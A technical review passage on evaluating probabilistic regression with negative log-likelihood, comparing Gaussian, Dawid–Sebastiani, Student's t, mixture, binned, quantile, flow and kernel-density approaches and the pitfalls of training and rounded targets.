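If a score is to be local, it has to be the logarithm. A local score has the form $s(y, p(y))$. For it to be proper, $p = q$ must minimise $\int q(y)\, s(y, p(y))\, dy$ among all densities that integrate to one. The Lagrange condition for this is

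$$q(y)\, s'(y, q(y)) = \lambda \quad \text{for every } y,$$

where the prime means the derivative in the second argument. The condition must hold for every possible $q$. Changing $q$ elsewhere leaves the left side at $y$ as it was, so $\lambda$ is the same constant throughout. Then $s'(y,p) = \lambda/p$, and $s$ is a multiple of $\log p$ plus a term that the forecast cannot affect. Waghmare and Ziegel prove the same result by another route.

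Whether locality is desirable is less clear. Its defenders see no reason to reward or punish a forecaster for the probabilities they gave to outcomes that did not happen. Others have the intuition that the forecast with its peak at 25 minutes was nearly right and deserves credit. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, conclude that the choice "appears ultimately subjective".

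A stronger reason to prefer the log-likelihood comes from hypothesis testing. Suppose the data come from one of two fully known distributions, $p$ or $q$, and a test must decide which. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no test with the same rate of false alarms detects $q$ more often than the test that declares $q$ whenever $q(y)/p(y)$ exceeds some threshold $k$. The proof is short. Let $\varphi(y) = 1$ where this test declares $q$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $\psi$ be any rival test. Then $(\varphi - \psi)(q - kp) \ge 0$ at every $y$, because $\varphi$ is 1 exactly where $q - kp$ is positive. Integrating gives

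$$\int \varphi q - \int \psi q \;\ge\; k\left(\int \varphi p - \int \psi p\right).$$

The left side is the difference in detection rates, and the bracket is the difference in false-alarm rates. So a test whose false-alarm rate is no higher than the likelihood-ratio test's cannot have a higher detection rate.

When $y$ is a whole test set of $N$ points, the logarithm of the ratio is $N$ times the difference between the two average NLLs, so comparing NLLs on a test set is the most powerful test. For the forecasts with standard deviations of 1 and 2, ten test points give an expected log ratio of 3.2, or odds of about 24 to 1.

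The theorem applies only when one of the two candidates is the true distribution. In a benchmark both forecasts are nearly always wrong, so the case for the NLL then depends on the KL argument. Both arguments also concern only the density that the researcher scores. If the researcher replaces each mixture with a moment-matched Gaussian, the likelihood ratio between the Gaussians is not the ratio between the original mixtures.

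### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

The moment-matched NLL has a justification that does not depend on normality. For a forecast with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the Dawid–Sebastiani score (1999) is

$$\mathrm{DSS} = \log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The moment-matched NLL is $\frac{1}{2}(\log 2\pi + \mathrm{DSS})$, so the two rank forecasts identically.

To see that the score is proper, let the truth $Q$ be any distribution with mean $m$ and finite, positive variance $v$. The expected squared error is $v + (m-\mu)^2$, so the expected score is

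$$\log\sigma^2 + \frac{v + (m-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

A forecast with the correct mean and variance scores $\log v + 1$. Subtracting this and writing $t = v/\sigma^2$ gives the penalty for a wrong forecast:

$$t - 1 - \log t + \frac{(m-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} \;\ge\; 0,$$

since $\log t \le t - 1$. The penalty is zero only when $\mu = m$ and $\sigma^2 = v$. Nothing in the proof uses the shape of $Q$. It also follows that every forecast with the right mean and variance gets the best possible score, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

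Non-normal data therefore do not make a moment-matched NLL meaningless. It remains a valid test of the mean and variance. For researchers who compare only Gaussian forecasts, the position is better still, because the divergence splits exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(m,v)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(m,v) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\big).$$

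The first term on the right is the penalty for using a Gaussian at all. It is the same for every Gaussian forecast, so their ranking depends only on the other term. In the example with peaks at $+1$ and $-1$, the first term is 1.61 nats, the gap between 1.42 and $-0.19$.

The score is also practical for Bayesian networks because it needs only the mean and variance of the predictive samples. Krüger and colleagues prove that, as a Markov chain produces more samples, the score converges to that of the exact predictive distribution if that distribution has a finite, positive variance. They needed much more restrictive conditions to prove convergence for the log score of an estimated density.

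For vector targets, the score is twice the multivariate Gaussian NLL without its constant. It is proper for the mean vector and the full covariance matrix. If the researcher keeps only the variances, the score is still proper, but it cannot distinguish forecasts that differ only in their correlations.

Another defence of the Gaussian form is that it has the largest entropy of all densities with a given mean and variance. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in *Beyond Homoscedasticity* to argue that the Gaussian builds the fewest assumptions into the model. More precisely, the expected NLL of $\mathcal{N}(m,v)$ is $\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e v)$ for every true distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Any other density has a higher expected NLL when the true distribution is $\mathcal{N}(m,v)$, so the Gaussian has the lowest worst-case expected NLL. But this argument assumes that only the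 mean and variance are known, and a researcher with a thousand samples from a predictive distribution knows considerably more.

The Gaussian log-likelihood can miss important errors when the data are multimodal, because it uses only the forecast's mean and variance. Suppose a bus journey is equally likely to last 15 or 31 minutes, which gives a mean of 23 and a variance of 64. A uniform forecast between 9.1 and 36.9 minutes has the same mean and variance, so it scores as well as the true distribution. A forecast with both peaks one minute early has a mean of 22 and scores slightly worse than a bell curve with mean 23 and variance 64. Yet the two-peaked forecast correctly gives a passenger a 50% chance of arriving within 20 minutes, while the bell curve gives her 35%. Simulations are needed to show how often the score misses errors of this kind in realistic problems.

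### The objection that the score mixes two things

In *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2021) object that the NLL rewards accurate predictions as well as well-calibrated uncertainty. In their example, the forecast is a standard normal. The values 0, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0 are bunched much too tightly for it, while 0.5, −0.4, 0, −1.9 and −0.7 look like plausible draws. Yet the bunched set gets the better (lower) NLL, 0.9 compared with 1.4 for the plausible set.

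This objection compares two datasets under one forecast, whereas a scoring rule compares forecasts on one dataset. On the bunched values, the best Gaussian centred on zero has an NLL of −1.34, which is 2.26 nats lower than the standard normal's. On the plausible values, the best such Gaussian beats the standard normal by only 0.003 nats. Relative to the best zero-centred Gaussian on each dataset, the standard normal therefore does much worse on the bunched values, which is the result Sicking and colleagues wanted.

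They also consider two Gaussian datasets with standard deviations $\sigma_1 < \sigma_2$, each scored under its own true distribution. Both forecasts are perfect, but the NLLs differ by $\log(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)$. This difference comes from the entropy term, which is the same for every model scored on the same dataset.

The objection still applies when one model is more accurate than another. Suppose model A's typical error is half of model B's, and B's predicted standard deviation matches its error. If A's did too, its NLL would be lower than B's by $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats. By the penalty formula above, A can therefore understate its standard deviation by a factor of 1.9 and still tie with B. Its 95% intervals would then contain only about 69% of outcomes, and a reader who saw only the two equal NLLs could not tell that A was badly overconfident.

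Every proper score mixes accuracy and calibration to some degree. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a general split of the expected score into miscalibration, minus the forecast's ability to discriminate between cases, plus the uncertainty of the problem itself. This mixing is arguably right for choosing a single model, since an accurate forecast is more useful than a calibrated but vague one. But it makes the NLL a poor basis for a claim about uncertainty alone, which also needs a separate calibration check.

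The results of Sicking and colleagues also show how far the two can diverge. On a dataset of red-wine ratings, a single network with a variance output had an average test NLL of about 14,573, against 2.53 for Monte Carlo dropout. Its calibration error was lower, at 0.61 against 0.73, and the typical prediction errors were close. The high NLL probably came from a few outcomes that lay very many predicted standard deviations from the mean. The Gaussian NLL grows with the square of that distance, so it penalizes outliers much more heavily than the CRPS does.

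### Training on the score can go wrong

The true distribution minimizes the expected value of a proper score, but a network trained on that score may not reach the minimum. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer et al. (2022) trained a network with mean and variance outputs on a sine curve of amplitude 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. After ten million updates on the Gaussian NLL, the network fitted only part of the curve and predicted a large variance for the rest. When trained on squared error, it learned the mean in 100,000 updates.

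Seitzer and colleagues trace the failure to the gradient. Early in training the network learns roughly the best straight line, and its variance grows to match the errors. The errors above and below the line balance, so the gradient does little to move the network away from this fit. Once the network begins to fit one part of the curve, the variance there shrinks. The derivative of the NLL with respect to the mean is $(\mu - y)/\sigma^2$, so the well-fitted points then influence the weights much more than the badly fitted ones. Fitting them better shrinks their variance further, which increases the imbalance. In the sine example, the effective probability of sampling a point from the badly fitted region fell from about $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$.

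Their remedy, the $\beta$-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by its own predicted variance raised to a power:

$$\sigma^{2\beta}\left[\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

The training software treats the factor $\sigma^{2\beta}$ as a constant when it computes gradients. The factor therefore changes how strongly each point pulls, but the variance that the network aims for is still the expected squared error. The gradient for the mean becomes $(\mu - y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. For a badly fitted point with an error of 0.3 and a well-fitted one with an error of 0.01, each with a predicted standard deviation equal to its error, the pulls are:

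| $\beta$ | Pull of the badly fitted point | Pull of the well-fitted point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary NLL) | 3.3 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (as in squared error) | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Seitzer and colleagues found that $\beta = 0.5$ was generally the best compromise. On a benchmark of buildings' energy use, it cut the typical error from 2.25 to 1.12 and raised the log-likelihood from −3.22 to −2.41. In predicting the motion of a sliding object, it cut the error from 0.0192 to 0.0064. In predicting depth from photographs, it reduced the error slightly, but the log-likelihood fell from −4.52 to −7.50. Losses based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian, generally gave better likelihoods than the $\beta$-NLL but less accurate means.

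None of this counts against the NLL as a test score. The weighted loss is unsuitable for evaluation, and Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the ordinary NLL. But a poor test NLL may reflect failed optimisation rather than a weakness in the method being benchmarked.

Later work disagrees about how common the fault is. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) suggests it may explain why a few training runs turn out unusually bad at intermediate dataset sizes, but does not claim to prove this. Zhou and colleagues argue that it is worst for rare targets, such as the ages of very old people in photographs, because these have the largest errors and so the least influence on training. They train the mean on squared error, with more weight on points that are rare and uncertain, and fit the variance separately. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), on predicting particle-scattering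 amplitudes, tested a different parametrisation of the Gaussian that is meant to stabilise training, and found that the ordinary Gaussian loss was more accurate on data without noise.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mostly did not see the fault. They trained networks on molecular, face and tabular data until the mean stopped improving, and the ordinary NLL gave means about as accurate as those from squared error. They suspect that other researchers stop training when the validation NLL is best, which can be before the mean has converged. Early stopping cannot explain the sine example, which ran for ten million updates. Network size may explain more of the difference, since Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks did better, and Jordahn and colleagues studied networks large enough to fit every training point.

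Such networks have the opposite problem. Once the training errors approach zero, the likelihood only pushes the variance towards zero as well, and the network becomes extremely overconfident on new data. Regularisation, which penalises complicated functions, does not easily fix this. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) describes a sharp boundary between extreme overfitting and predicting the same mean for every input, and a very small amount of regularisation on the mean is enough to cross it.

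Changing the weights in the loss doesn't remove this overconfidence, because the network still learns the variance from errors on data that the mean has already fitted. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested this on networks that infer a simulator's parameters. The $\beta$-NLL with $\beta = 1$ raised the test log-likelihood by about 0.9 nats, less than a tenth of the gain from cross-fitting, and the forecasts remained overconfident.

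Jordahn and colleagues train the mean first, freeze it, and then fit small models of the variance to the network's internal layers by minimising the Gaussian NLL on held-out data. David Nix and Andreas Weigend did something similar with shallow networks in 1994. Jordahn's method matched or beat networks that learned the mean and variance jointly on most datasets, even when those networks' variances were rescaled on the same held-out data, though the $\beta$-NLL did better on California house prices. On UMA, a model of atomic interactions trained on 100 million molecules, Jordahn's method achieved a test NLL of −1.36, compared with 0.29 for a constant variance, without retraining the model.

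## The case for a log-likelihood with a richer density

The arguments from KL divergence and likelihood ratios hold for any predictive density, so one can accept both and still object to the Gaussian. On this view, researchers should keep the log score but choose an observation model that can fit the shape of the data. In the two-peak example, this could recover the 1.61 nats that even the best Gaussian loses.

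Using a richer density requires a small change to the network. The last layer outputs the parameters of that density instead of a Gaussian's, and training minimises its NLL. The available densities differ mainly in the shapes they allow and in how many outputs they can handle.

### Student's t

Student's t-distribution is a bell curve whose tails shrink more slowly than a Gaussian's. With location $\mu$, scale $\tau$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom, its NLL is

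$$\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu\tau^2}\Big)+\log\tau+c_\nu,$$

where $c_\nu$ depends only on $\nu$. A smaller $\nu$ gives heavier tails, and for large $\nu$ the density is practically Gaussian. The network outputs $\mu$ and $\tau$, and researchers often fix $\nu$ in advance.

The Student-t NLL puts the squared error inside a logarithm, so one very bad prediction is much less likely to dominate the average. With $\nu = 5$ and the scale set to give a standard deviation of 1, an outcome ten standard deviations from the mean has an NLL of 11.3, compared with 50.9 under a Gaussian. If the data are Gaussian, the heavier tails raise the average NLL by only about 0.025 nats.

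In *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026) compared Gaussian, skew-normal and Student's t observation models in BNNs trained by variational inference. Most of their data was synthetic, so they knew the noise distribution. One task was the curve $y = x^3$ with Gaussian, gamma or Student's t noise, and another had 20 inputs and 5 outputs and also used Laplace and lognormal noise. They ran each configuration with 30 random seeds and compared the models by squared error and by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with the outcome and needs no density. They did not report the NLL.

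The model that matched the noise mostly did not do best, contrary to what they expected. On the cubic curve with Gaussian noise and 300 points, the Gaussian model had the better CRPS for three of the four network shapes. With 3,000 points or more, Student's t was as good or better, whatever the noise. It also did better in most of the 20-input experiments, but with large Gaussian noise and 50,000 points, the Gaussian model had the better CRPS for three of the four networks. On two real datasets, a power plant's output and German electricity demand, Student's t had the lower CRPS in 17 of 18 configurations.

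The result is useful to practitioners, but it is weaker evidence for heavy-tailed densities than it looks, because the largest gains came from networks that failed to train. With Gaussian noise, 3,000 points and four layers of eight units, the mean squared error was 133 for the Gaussian model and 11 for the Student's t model. Networks that learned the curve had errors of about 0.7, and a network that predicted the same value for every input would have had an error of roughly 165, so most of the Gaussian runs seem to have learned very little. With 30,000 points, the two models had the same CRPS to two decimals for three of the four network shapes.

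The study also computes the width of the density in an unusual way. Hsia and colleagues run the network with ten sampled sets of weights during training and use the mean and standard deviation of the ten outputs as those of the density. The network has no separate noise output, so the spread of the weights has to represent the noise in the data. If the mean and standard deviation are estimated from ten draws from a normal distribution, the standard predictive distribution for an eleventh draw is a Student's t with nine degrees of freedom, not a Gaussian. Some of the advantage may therefore come from estimating the width from ten numbers, and it might disappear in a network that outputs its variance.

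Their choice of $\nu = 5$ rests on a comparison in which $\nu = 2$ gave a CRPS of 4.54 and every value from 5 to 15 gave 0.14. But their formula for the scale contains the factor $\sqrt{(\nu-2)/\nu}$, which is zero at $\nu = 2$, so the poor result there is not evidence about very heavy tails.

None of the generated noise distributions had more than one peak. A Student's t density is symmetric and has a single peak, so it helps with outliers but cannot model the bus that takes either 15 or 31 minutes.

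### Mixture density networks

The mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, can have several peaks. For each input it outputs $K$ weights, $K$ means and $K$ variances, which define the density

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, \mathcal{N}\big(y;\mu_k(x),\sigma_k^2(x)\big).$$

A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities, makes the weights positive and sum to one. Networks usually apply an exponential to keep the variances positive.

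A mixture density network's formula resembles an ensemble's mixture, but one set of weights produces all its components. These components differ because similar inputs led to different outcomes, whereas ensemble members differ because the training data left the network's weights uncertain.

With several outputs, each component needs a covariance matrix. In *Deep Modeling of Non-Gaussian Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Acharya, Lee and colleagues (2024) have the network output the factors of $\Sigma = LDL^\top$, where $L$ is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and $D$ is diagonal and positive. Any such factors give a valid covariance. For 6 outputs, the network then produces 28 numbers per component.

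Ghosh and Barnett (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks vs. Mixture Density Networks*, compared a five-component mixture network with a BNN trained by variational inference. Both had one hidden layer of 50 units. The data were 800 points from each of four processes, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The mixture network had the lower test NLL on all four, with −0.19 against the BNN's 1.08 on a cubic curve, 1.26 against 3.56 on a piecewise curve, −0.15 against 20.47 on a sum of two sine waves, and 0.59 against 37.35 on a target with two peaks at $\pm(x+1)$.

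Most of these differences don't come from the shape of the density. In the first three cases the target is exactly Gaussian given the input, so the extra components are unnecessary. The best possible NLL there is −0.88, and the mixture network was at least 0.7 nats worse. In the two-peak case, a single Gaussian centred on zero would have scored 2.1 with the right constant variance and 1.6 with the right input-dependent variance. The BNN's score of 37 therefore means that its variance was far too small. This may be partly because Ghosh and Barnett's formula for the BNN's predictive standard deviation counts only the disagreement between weight samples and omits the noise.

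The comparison lacks a control, an ordinary network with a mean and a variance output. Such a network could reach 1.6, so the mixture network's 0.59 is an improvement of about one nat, which is a better estimate of what the extra components contributed. Ghosh and Barnett also trained both models to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, but compared those results only with plots of the mean and standard deviation, which can't show whether the mixtures found real peaks.

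### Bins and quantiles

Regression can also borrow the flexibility of classification. One divides the range of the target into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin through a softmax. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024) gives the density inside bin $i$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{w_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the bin's probability and $w_i$ its width. If the network gives a probability of 0.3 to a bin of width 0.1, the density there is 3 and the NLL is $-\log 3 = -1.10$.

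The training loss can omit the bin width, because $\log(h_i/w_i) = \log h_i - \log w_i$ and the second term does not depend on the network. A reported score has to include it, however. Without the width, the NLL in the example would be $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$, which is not comparable with the NLL of a Gaussian or of a network with different bins.

A histogram can take any shape at the resolution of its bins, but it covers only a limited range. An outcome outside that range has zero density and an infinite NLL. The number of bins grows exponentially with the number of outputs. With 40 bins per output, two outputs need 1,600 bins and six need 4.1 billion. Acharya and colleagues consider the method practical for at most three outputs.

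Quantile regression fixes the probabilities and learns the positions instead. The network outputs, say, 100 values, and the true outcome should fall below the value for level $\kappa$ with probability $\kappa$. The training loss, called the pinball loss, adds $\kappa$ for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the predicted value and $1-\kappa$ for each unit by which it falls short. At $\kappa = 0.9$, underpredicting by a minute adds nine times as much loss as overpredicting by a minute, so the average loss is lowest at the value that 90% of journeys stay below. The density between two neighbouring quantiles is the probability between them divided by the distance between them.

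Both methods describe the noise in the data with a single set of weights. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), by researchers at Google, adds epistemic uncertainty without sampling. Only the last layer's weights are uncertain, with a Gaussian posterior of mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$. The rest of the network turns the input into features $\phi(x)$. Each output of the last layer, before the softmax, is then Gaussian with mean $m = \bar w^\top \phi(x)$ and variance $s^2 = \phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x)$. For bins, the averaged probabilities are approximately

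$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

Suppose two bins have logits with means 2 and 0. If $s^2 = 0$, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. If $s^2 = 7.6$, the means are divided by $\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8} \approx 2$, and the probabilities move closer together, to 0.73 and 0.27. For quantiles, the pinball loss can be averaged exactly over a Gaussian, so training needs no sampled weights either.

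The Google researchers tested the method on three datasets: WeChat and KuaiRec, where the target is how much of a short video a user watches, and a set of Uber rides. The targets are not Gaussian overall. WeChat's has sharp peaks for videos that users skip or finish, KuaiRec's has a long tail and a spike at the maximum, and Uber's has two smooth peaks. However, these distributions are over all inputs, and a target with two peaks overall can have only one at each input.

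The comparison rests on the CRPS and on an NLL of an unusual kind. The researchers divided the range into ten equal buckets and scored minus the log of the probability of the correct bucket, for every method. This makes bins, quantiles and Gaussians comparable, but it ignores the shape of the forecast inside a bucket. A forecast that gives every bucket the same probability scores $\log 10 = 2.30$, which is a useful reference for the results:

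| Method | WeChat | KuaiRec | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each bucket | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Gaussian | 2.17 | 1.51 | 2.68 |
| Gaussian with a distance-aware last layer (SNGP) | 2.27 | 1.75 | 1.87 |
| Mixture density network | 1.95 | 1.29 | 4.01 |
| Quantiles, ordinary last layer | 2.03 | 1.39 | 2.37 |
| Quantiles, Bayesian last layer | 1.96 | 1.37 | 1.78 |
| Bins, ordinary last layer | 1.92 | 1.40 | 2.53 |
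| Bins, Bayesian last layer | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.78 |

On the two video datasets, every flexible density beat every Gaussian one, by 0.1 nats or more in most cases. On Uber, however, the plain Gaussian, the mixture network and the ordinary versions of bins and quantiles all did worse than a forecast that ignores the input. SNGP, which still predicts a Gaussian, came within 0.1 nats of the best methods, so on Uber the shape of the density mattered less than keeping the network from being overconfident.

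### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow starts from a variable $z$ with a simple density $\pi$, usually a standard Gaussian, and passes it through an invertible function $f$. The network outputs the parameters of $f$ for each input. The density of $y = f(z; x)$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \pi\big(f^{-1}(y;x)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(y;x)}{\partial y}\right|.$$

The determinant corrects for stretching. Suppose $y = e^z$. The value $y = 2$ comes from $z = 0.69$, where the Gaussian density is 0.314. Near that point the function doubles the length of intervals, so the density of $y$ is half as large, 0.157, and the NLL is 1.85. Practical flows chain several functions with many adjustable parameters, such as increasing splines, which are invertible. The NLL is exact, and unlike a histogram, a flow can handle many outputs.

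*Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler et al., 2021) compared flows with two Gaussian models, one with a constant variance and one with a variance output. The main test had two equally likely curves, $x^3 - 50$ and $x^3 + 50$, with noise of standard deviation 3 and 1,000 training points. A repeat with only 50 training points gave a test NLL of 144.5 for the constant variance, 5.40 for the variance output and 3.82 for the flow. The constant-variance model scored so badly because its standard deviation was fixed at 3, the noise around a single curve. The best possible score for a Gaussian is 5.33, and the true distribution scores 3.21. The variance output removed nearly all of the excess over the true distribution's score, and the flow removed about three quarters of what remained.

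The flow added less on real data. When the task was to predict a car's steering angle from camera images, the NLL was −2.00 for the Gaussian with constant variance, −2.76 for the Gaussian with a variance output and −2.91 for the flow. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the flow's advantage over the better Gaussian could be due to noise.

Acharya and colleagues compared the three kinds of flexible density on simulated targets with several skewed or heavy-tailed peaks. Each model had 100,000 training points, and since the true density was known, its own NLL served as a reference:

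| Model | 1 output | 2 outputs | 6 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.688 | 1.432 | 3.247 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.634 | 1.203 | 2.049 |
| Bins | 0.645 | 1.171 | – |
| Normalizing flow | 0.901 | 1.194 | 1.927 |
| True density | 0.626 | 1.160 | 1.834 |

With one output, the Gaussian scored only 0.06 nats below the true density even though the data had several peaks, and the flow did worse than the Gaussian. With six outputs, the Gaussian scored 1.4 nats below the true density and the flow 0.09. The evidence for richer densities is therefore clearest with more outputs, where the Gaussian assumption is hardest to check. However, the simulation used a great deal of training data and did not test the hundreds of outputs found in some applications.

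They also tested the models on a navigation system that locates an aircraft by matching its camera images to satellite pictures. All three flexible densities beat the current practice, a fixed Gaussian, at modelling the two-dimensional match errors. The Gaussian had an NLL of 5.22, against 4.56 for the mixture, 3.24 for bins and 2.99 for the flow. Part of the flow's lead over the bins probably comes from resolution, because each bin was a whole pixel. The team nevertheless found the mixture more useful for the aircraft, because the flow ran too slowly and the mixture's covariances fitted the existing software. The mixture cut the median position error by 47%.

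### Fitting noise and missing data

A more flexible density needs more data to estimate. Cervera and colleagues also trained on 20 points from a single cubic curve with Gaussian noise. The constant-variance Gaussian scored 2.70, close to the ideal 2.52, while the Gaussian with a variance output scored 3.36 and the flow 3.43. The flow's result also varied much more between runs. With so few points, both richer models could fit chance features of the sample.

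How much flexibility is useful depends on the dataset, not only on the amount of data. The mixture network had the best NLL of any method on KuaiRec and the worst on Uber. Even its win on KuaiRec is ambiguous, because its CRPS there was 0.212, worse than the quantile method's 0.196. In the same experiments, raising the number of bins from 20 to 40 improved the NLL on all three datasets, but going beyond 40 helped little and often made the CRPS worse. Very narrow bins let a network concentrate probability in a small range, which worsens the CRPS if the outcome falls just outside it.

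A richer observation model also describes only the spread of outcomes in the training data. It doesn't represent uncertainty about inputs unlike any in the training set. In the experiment with the two cubic curves, the flow's forecasts were most certain outside the range of the training inputs. Averaging over the weights is the usual way to represent uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. A flexible density doesn't replace that averaging, but the two can be combined. Averaging five mixture networks with five components each gives a mixture with 25 components, and averaging five histograms gives another histogram. In both cases the NLL can be computed exactly, without fitting a density to samples.

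It is harder to say how much averaging over weights helps. In Cervera and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the flow's NLL on the two curves from 3.82 to 3.75, a change well within the standard error of about 0.4. But their test inputs came from the training range, where averaging helps least. In the Google experiments, a Bayesian last layer made no real difference to the bin network's score on WeChat, which had plenty of data, and improved it by 0.75 nats on the sparser Uber data. That gain probably overstates the effect of averaging, because the Bayesian versions also limited how much each layer could stretch the distances between inputs. A plain ensemble of five bin networks, which only averages, improved the Uber score by just 0.2 nats.

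### Rounded and repeated targets

A density has no upper limit, and a flexible model can exploit this when exact values recur. Suppose a bus company records journeys in whole minutes, and a model gives probability $P(k)$ to a journey of $k$ minutes. Place a narrow Gaussian of standard deviation $\tau$ on every whole minute. The NLL of a recorded journey is then

$$-\log P(k) + \log \tau + 0.92.$$

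Each tenfold reduction in $\tau$ lowers the NLL by 2.30 nats, without limit. The narrower spikes give the passenger no new information, yet the gain soon exceeds almost every real difference between methods reported above.

A mixture density can lower the average NLL without limit even if only some of the targets repeat. It can put half its weight on any smooth density and the other half on a spike at a common value. The NLL of the other targets is then at most $\log 2 = 0.69$ higher than under the smooth density alone, while the NLL of targets at the common value falls without limit as the spike narrows. If 10% of targets have that value, every tenfold narrowing lowers the average NLL by 0.23. This can happen with KuaiRec, where many targets equal the maximum, and with the wine ratings in the standard UCI benchmarks, which are whole numbers.

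A single Gaussian is much less exposed to this problem because it can be narrow in only one place, and outcomes elsewhere would then have an enormous NLL. The problem therefore mainly affects richer densities. A mixture network or a flow can get a better NLL than a Gaussian on rounded data without forecasting any better.

Researchers who model images met this early, because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) describes how a continuous density trained on such data can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods. The usual remedy is to add random noise, uniform over the rounding step, to each value. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) calls this standard practice. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) had already related the log-likelihood on the noisy data to that of a discrete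 model, and *Flow++* (2019) uses the relation to show why the spikes stop paying off. If the step is 1 and $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the concavity of the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\log p(k+u)\big] \;\le\; \log \int_0^1 p(k+u)\, du = \log P(k) \;\le\; 0.$$

The middle term is the log of the probability that the model gives to the whole interval, and a probability can't exceed one. A narrow spike now scores badly because most of the noisy values fall outside it.

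In a regression benchmark, the noise must also be added to the test targets, with the same width for every method. Another option is to skip the noise and score $-\log P(k)$ by integrating each model's density over the rounding interval. The ten-bucket NLL in the Google study takes this second approach, although its buckets are much wider than rounding requires.

Adding noise to the targets during training does not always stop learned bins from collapsing. *AdaCat* (2022) reports that when a model learned the widths of its bins, some shrank to almost nothing even on continuous data. Adding one random draw of noise to each target did not prevent this, but smoothing the target exactly instead of by sampling did. Bins of fixed width avoid the collapse because a bin of width $w$ can never have a density above $1/w$. But on rounded targets, a researcher can still lower the NLL just by choosing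 narrower bins. For the same forecast of whole minutes, the lowest possible NLL is −2.30 with bins of 0.1 minutes and −4.61 with bins of 0.01 minutes.

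## The case for estimating the density from samples

A researcher has to choose a mixture density network or a flow before training, but can estimate a density from samples without changing the model. The researcher draws many targets from the predictive distribution, fits a nonparametric density to them, and takes the negative log of that density at the observed target. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (Bengio, Yao and Cho, 2014) traces this procedure to 2010 work by Olivier Breuleux and colleagues.

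Estimating the density from samples suits models that yield only samples. *Physics-informed random neural architectures on compact boundaryless multiply connected manifolds* (2026) describes networks whose architecture and weights are both random, so the output density has no usable formula. *FlowATC* (2026) forecasts aircraft paths by generating 20 possible future positions. A common measure in that field is the error of the closest position alone, whereas a fitted density takes all 20 into account.

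### Kernels and bandwidths

The usual choice is a kernel density estimate (KDE), also called a Parzen window estimate, which places a small bump on every sample and adds the bumps up. For $n$ sampled targets $y_i$ with $d$ components each, it is

$$\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\Big(\frac{y-y_i}{h}\Big).$$

The kernel $K$ is the shape of the bump, most often a standard Gaussian density, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. If $h$ is very small, the estimate has a narrow spike at each sample, and an outcome that falls between two samples gets a very large NLL. If $h$ is very large, the bumps merge and hide the shape of the predictive distribution.

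With one output, a common rule of thumb by Bernard Silverman sets $h = 1.06\,\hat\sigma n^{-1/5}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the samples. The rule assumes roughly Gaussian data, which is the assumption that estimating the density from samples is meant to avoid. Suppose again that the target has peaks at $+1$ and $-1$ with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and that the model's samples come from exactly this distribution. Their overall standard deviation is about 1, so with 1,000 samples the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.27, nearly three times the width of a peak. The expected NLL is then 0.42, compared with $-0.19$ for the true density and 1.42 for the matched Gaussian. A bandwidth of 0.03, suited to a single peak, would give about $-0.18$. With only 20 samples, the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.59 and an NLL of about 1.1, which loses most of the benefit over the Gaussian.

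*Social-Implicit* (2022), on forecasting where pedestrians walk, raises the same worry about real datasets, where samples are few and the score is sensitive to the choice of kernel. *Parametric Prior Mapping Framework for Non-stationary Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses a KDE in training and varies its bandwidth on four datasets. Forecasts improved substantially as the bandwidth rose from very small values, then worsened when it became too large.

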